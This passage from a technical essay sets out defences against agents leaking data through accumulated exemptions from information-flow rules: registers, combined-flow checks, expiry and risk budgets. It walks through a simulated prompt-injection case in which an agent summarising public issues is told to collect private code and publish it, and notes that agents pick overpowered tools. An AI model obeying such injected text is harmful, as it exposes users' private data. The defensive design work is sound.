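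The writing on normalisation of deviance has a similar problem. Luu's *Normalization of deviance* collects practices at software companies that shock outsiders but seem normal to staff, such as losing perhaps half of all new employees within a year. Anecdotes like these are memorable because the practices are extreme. People are less likely to write about a company that relaxed a rule and then restored it, or about an allowlist that stayed at three entries.

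The known cases can also leave out systems where exemptions spread. Linux and the web are unusually open to inspection, but companies have little reason to publish the exemptions in their internal systems. KSOS's developers published a list of the programs they had to trust, but that list describes one design and doesn't show how it changed in use.

There is enough evidence to conclude that a default, a new feature or a change of ownership can widen an exemption without anyone deciding to widen it. The evidence doesn't establish how fast this happens or that it always does. For agents, the available figures cover approval settings rather than exemptions from flow labels, which were still experimental in 2026.

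## Keeping exemptions from spreading

An exemption can widen without anyone deciding to widen it, so a careful initial decision isn't enough. Someone has to keep a list of the exemptions and work out what they allow in combination. Old exemptions also have to end unless there is still a reason for them.

### The exemption register

A register is a file with one entry for each exemption. For the function that tells the issue-sorting agent whether a private setting is on, the entry might be:

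| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| component and version | `check_setting` 1.2, with a digest of its code |
| flow allowed | "on" or "off", from one line of one private file to comments in one public repository, once per issue |
| reason | the agent needs the setting to answer crash reports, about five times a week |
| owner | one named maintainer |
| evidence | two people read all 40 lines of code and the settings that control it |
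| expiry date | 31 March 2027 |
| test for abuse | put a made-up password in the private file, send issues that ask for it, and fail if the function returns anything except "on" or "off", or answers twice for one issue |

The description of the flow has to be exact enough for a stranger to decide whether a particular transfer is covered. "Access to the repository" is too vague. The owner should be one person rather than a team, because each team member may assume that someone else will answer the reminder.

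The scaffold should load its exemptions from the register and refuse any others. If developers grant exemptions in code and describe them in a separate document, the document will soon be out of date. The register should also list informal exemptions, including allowlist entries, standing approvals, permissive defaults for unlabelled tools and anything that can change a label. The agent must not be able to edit the register or the scaffold's other configuration files.

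### What exemptions open together

Suppose an agent has four sources and four sinks, which makes 16 pairs. The rules let text from the public web go to all four sinks. Text from a private repository may go to the user's screen and the internal chat, while text from the inbox and the payroll may go only to the screen. Eight of the 16 pairs are therefore open.

The company then exempts two components. A summariser reads every source and writes to the internal chat and public comments. A link previewer fetches previews of links that people post in the chat, and in doing so sends chat content to the web. The table shows what opens each pair:

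| Source | User's screen | Internal chat | Public comment | Web request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| public web | rules | rules | rules | rules |
| private repository | rules | rules | summariser | previewer |
| inbox | rules | summariser | summariser | both together |
| payroll | rules | summariser | summariser | both together |

The summariser's exemption alone opens five more pairs, and the previewer's alone opens one. Someone who reviewed the two exemptions separately would therefore expect 14 open pairs, but all 16 are open when both are in force.

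Each reviewer is right about the component they reviewed. The previewer can't read the payroll, and under the rules the chat holds only text from the web and the repository. The summariser can't make web requests. The payroll reaches the web only because the summariser puts it in the chat and the previewer sends it out from there, so no entry in the register describes that flow.

A short program can find such flows:

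1. For each source, start with the sinks that the rules allow.
2. Check whether each exempt component can read the source, or any sink that the source's data has reached. If it can, add every sink the component writes to.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

For the payroll, the program starts with the screen, then adds the chat and public comments because of the summariser, and web requests because of the previewer, which reads the chat. Ordinary components don't need the second step, because a payroll figure in the chat keeps its label and the normal checks still apply. If an exemption gives a component's output a lower label, the program also has to add every sink that the lower label permits.

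The answer depends on an accurate map of what each component reads and writes. This map assumes that no component reads a public comment after it is posted. If the agent can later read that comment as an ordinary web page, the text counts as public, and the summariser alone opens all 16 pairs. The map also needs to include shared services, such as the package registry in the Hugging Face incident. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that containment is particularly hard to validate when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

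An open pair also doesn't show how much information can flow. A function that returns "on" or "off" and a summariser that writes free text both open a pair, so reviewers still need the register to record the exact flow.

### Checking every change

Developers can run this program whenever they change a rule, component or tool, and make the build fail if it finds a pair that nobody has approved. The program should compare the pairs themselves and not just count them, because a change that closes the repository's path to the chat and opens the payroll's path to public comments leaves the total the same.

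Only new exemptions need a person's approval. Removing one can be automatic because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, narrowing the set of permitted actions keeps every earlier prohibition in place if enforcement is correct and unchanged.

The calculation takes little compute, but the map takes work to build because someone has to record what every component reads and writes. A failed build can also delay work unrelated to the exemption. A map built from tool descriptions will start with errors, since the descriptions don't always match the code. Servers can add tools after the build, so the scaffold should refuse any tool that isn't on the map.

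The check can also become a formality, because a developer with a failed build and a deadline has the same incentive to approve a new pair as to grant a new exemption. A company can forbid approval of the most damaging pairs, such as payroll to public comments. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) call this kind of limit a ceiling in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. Theirs stops one session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside.

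Logic supports this control more than trials do. If the map is complete and the labels are correct, the program finds every open pair. The calculation can't measure how well teams keep such maps up to date.

### Expiry by default

If an exemption ends on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, removing it takes no effort and keeping it does. How much this helps depends on how readily people renew. If a team grants *a* exemptions a month, each lasts *T* months, and owners renew a share *q* of them every time, the total approaches *aT*/(1 − *q*). For a team that grants two a month for six months each:

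| Share renewed each time | Average life of an exemption | Total the team approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 24 |
| 90% | 5 years | 120 |
| 99% | 50 years | 1,200 |

Renewing an exemption without reconsidering it is therefore almost the same as giving it no expiry date, and it is likely to happen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. The study is about prompts from agents, but someone who fills in a renewal form every six months is making the same kind of decision.

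Owners are less likely to renew an exemption without thinking if renewal takes some work. The register could require them to rerun the test for abuse, attach a log of recent use and try the task again under the ordinary rules. At a 90% renewal rate, the team in the table would eventually have 20 exemptions coming due each month. If each renewal took an hour, that would be about half a week's work for one person.

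An exemption's expiry can also stop an important service. If a credential proxy's exemption expires overnight, every agent that depends on the proxy fails until morning. Sending reminders and setting expiry dates on working days reduce this risk. Owners may also try to avoid it by choosing dates many years away, so the register needs a maximum exemption period.

Agents make much shorter periods possible. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that computes new permissions for each task from the agent's role, the company's policy and the task itself. The paper argues that companies settled for role-based permissions because nobody could redo a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute the permissions each time. It reports that this is feasible, and an agent can't leak a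 credential it never received. But Parkinson and colleagues caution that a system can underestimate or overestimate what a task needs.

One proposal uses leases, which are permissions that expire unless the agent requests them again. More powerful permissions have shorter leases. In the proposal's example, an agent could have permission to read a repository for up to 60 minutes and to write to it for up to 20. A person could not review renewals that often, so software has to decide them, and the limits the owner sets in advance effectively define the exemption.

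NVIDIA recommends managing how long sandboxes last so that code and secrets don't accumulate in them. Replacing a sandbox regularly would also clear any approvals stored inside it.

### Removing exemptions that nobody uses

Many exemptions could probably be removed. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permission than they needed. These figures cover ordinary access permissions, not exemptions from flow labels, and they don't measure how often removing an unused permission breaks something.

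The main danger in deleting unused exemptions is removing one that is rarely used but necessary. A program that restores files from a backup may need its exemption only once a year, but urgently. If the need arises at random, about once a year on average, the chance that it doesn't arise in a given 90 days is e^(−90/365), or 78%. A rule that deletes any exemption unused for 90 days would therefore remove most of these the first time it ran. The chance of no use in a full year is still 37%.

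Developers can reduce the damage by recording an exemption's expected frequency of use in the register, as the sample entry does, and by suspending the exemption before deleting it. The entry and its evidence stay on file during the suspension, so the owner can restore the exemption quickly. For emergencies, a tested way to grant an exemption for an hour may be better than a standing exemption.

Logs can also make an exemption look more necessary than it is. An exempt summariser may write to the chat every day, but if everything it wrote came from the public web, the ordinary rules would have allowed those messages anyway. The log should count an exemption as used only when the ordinary rules would have blocked the flow.

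The usage log also has to be detailed. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant with a broad type of GitHub access token, which lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A log that records only "GitHub access" would show daily use but would not show that the token's access could be narrowed.

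Even a detailed log records what an agent did, not what it needed to do. In a test that Parkinson and colleagues cite, six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of scenarios. An attacker's use of an exemption would also count as activity. Parkinson and colleagues propose that owners review permissions that are used frequently, because use is evidence of need but not of safety. They also propose that audits flag unused standing permissions for removal.

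A system can prune exemptions only if it has a way to revoke them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted, although most of the five commercial agents it examined did. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, including their permissions and credentials, and found that the research focuses more on storing and retrieving that information than on controlling it or giving it up. They don't claim to have covered the whole field, but their finding suggests that research on agents offers little guidance on pruning.

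### Re-examining a component that has changed

The evidence for an exemption applies to the version of the component that somebody examined. A change to its code, model, prompt or tools can invalidate that evidence. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, attacks that often succeeded against one undefended model never worked on another, so a test result from one model is poor evidence about its replacement.

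The scaffold can enforce re-examination by computing a digest of the component's code, model version, prompt, tool list and settings. If the digest no longer matches the one in the register, the scaffold suspends the exemption until the component passes its test for abuse. The digest won't detect changes outside the component, such as a company opening an internal chat to contractors or a listed web address changing hands, so the owner has to check for these at each renewal.

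Suspending an exemption at every update is burdensome for a component that changes weekly. Developers could rerun the automatic test after each update and repeat the full examination only when the model or the tools change. But this gives them an incentive to call every change minor, and many minor changes can together produce a component very different from the one examined. A fixed test also can't show how the new version would respond to an attacker who adapts to it.

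It is better to give the exemption to a component that rarely changes. On HiStar, for example, updating the virus scanner was no reason to re-examine the short program that released its results. Similarly, developers could replace an agent's model as often as they wanted if a short, fixed function released the agent's results.

Hosted models complicate this control because the provider can alter a model without changing its name, and the digest will still match. Pinning an exact version helps where the provider offers one. Otherwise, the owner can run the test for abuse on a schedule instead of waiting for a visible change.

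### Capping the total

If a company limits the number of exemptions, so that a team has to give one up before it gets another, it rewards teams for merging them. Suppose a team has three exemptions, each of which lets data flow from a different source to a different sink. If the team replaces them with one exemption for a component that reads all three sources and writes to all three sinks, the number of exemptions falls from three to one, but the number of permitted flows rises from three to nine.

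Counting open pairs would catch that merger, but would treat one setting from the repository as equal to the whole payroll. A cap that reflects possible harm has to measure risk, which researchers have worked on for classified systems since at least 2004. That year JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, proposed that the government decide how much risk it could accept and then share information up to that level. The panel thought that minimising risk was the wrong goal, according to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004).

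The panel found that people avoided the existing system because it was too strict. For example, video from Predator drones in Iraq was officially unclassified, and the military protected it through improvised practices. A cap on exemptions that is too low can also lead people to share data by routes that no register covers.

JASON proposed paying for access with tokens. One token stood for the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document on screen for a day. But Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, point out that JASON gave no mathematical method for measuring the risk. They define it as

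risk = probability of damage × value of damage

The system allows an access if its risk is below a soft boundary and refuses it if the risk is above a hard boundary. In between, it allows the access but charges the difference between the risk and the soft boundary to the user's line of credit. With boundaries at 10 and 100, for example, an access with a risk of 40 uses 30 units of credit, so a user with 100 units could make three such accesses. The organisation reviews the charges and adjusts both the credit and the rules.

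Cheng and colleagues, who worked at IBM and the US Department of Defense, wanted to bring ad hoc exceptions inside the policy because overusing them could lead to unbounded risk. They say that the organisation's total risk always stays below the sum of all the lines of credit. But under their own rule, that can hold only for risk deducted from the credit, and even a thousand accesses just below the soft boundary use no credit. They also accept that the probabilities are guesses, and argue that every access decision is a guess, whether or not anyone puts a number on it.

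Charging for each exemption separately has the same weakness as reviewing each one separately. At one unit per pair, the charge would be five for the summariser and one for the previewer, although together they open eight pairs. The charge for an exemption has to depend on the exemptions already in force. If the previewer is already exempt, the charge for the summariser should be seven.

Parkinson and colleagues limit an agent's permissions with a budget that refills slowly. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The system multiplies the total weight by a factor that rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If the ceiling forbids three properties together, the factor is 1.5 when the session has one of them and 3 when it has two, and the system always refuses the third. Repeated requests use up the budget faster. The system deducts from the budget for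 every minute the agent holds a permission, and the agent loses all its extra permissions if the budget runs out.

A simulated attack illustrates this. An agent summarising public issues reads an injected instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. It starts requesting access to one private repository a minute, and its budget use rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. It gets access to eight repositories before there is too little left for a ninth, and it loses access to all eight when the budget runs out, about 18 minutes after the first request. The budget only limits how many repositories the agent can read and for how long, while the ceiling stops it from publishing the code.

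That limit may not matter much for secrets, because copying a password takes seconds. With the example's budget of 600 units and refill of 5 a minute, an agent can accumulate up to 900 units of extra access in an hour, enough to hold 15 basic read permissions for the whole hour at the lowest rate. Parkinson and colleagues therefore say that anything whose misuse is irreversible belongs under the ceiling or needs approval for each use. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* raises a similar objection to risk-based systems for people, since a malicious user may do damage before anyone limits it.

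Budgets also create practical problems. Parkinson and colleagues report that the designers of an earlier scheme found it hard to decide how much of the budget each task should use, and wondered whether people would use up whatever they had left before the budget reset. An injected agent could use up the budget and block legitimate work. Attackers can also learn which resources are sensitive from how much of the budget each one uses.

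The simulation uses numbers chosen to show how the rules interact, so it isn't evidence that budgets work. The paper proposes testing agents under four conditions: no information about privilege, an instruction to prefer less privilege, visible prices without a limit, and visible prices with an enforced budget. Comparing the last two would show whether prices alone change an agent's choices or do so only when the budget can run out.
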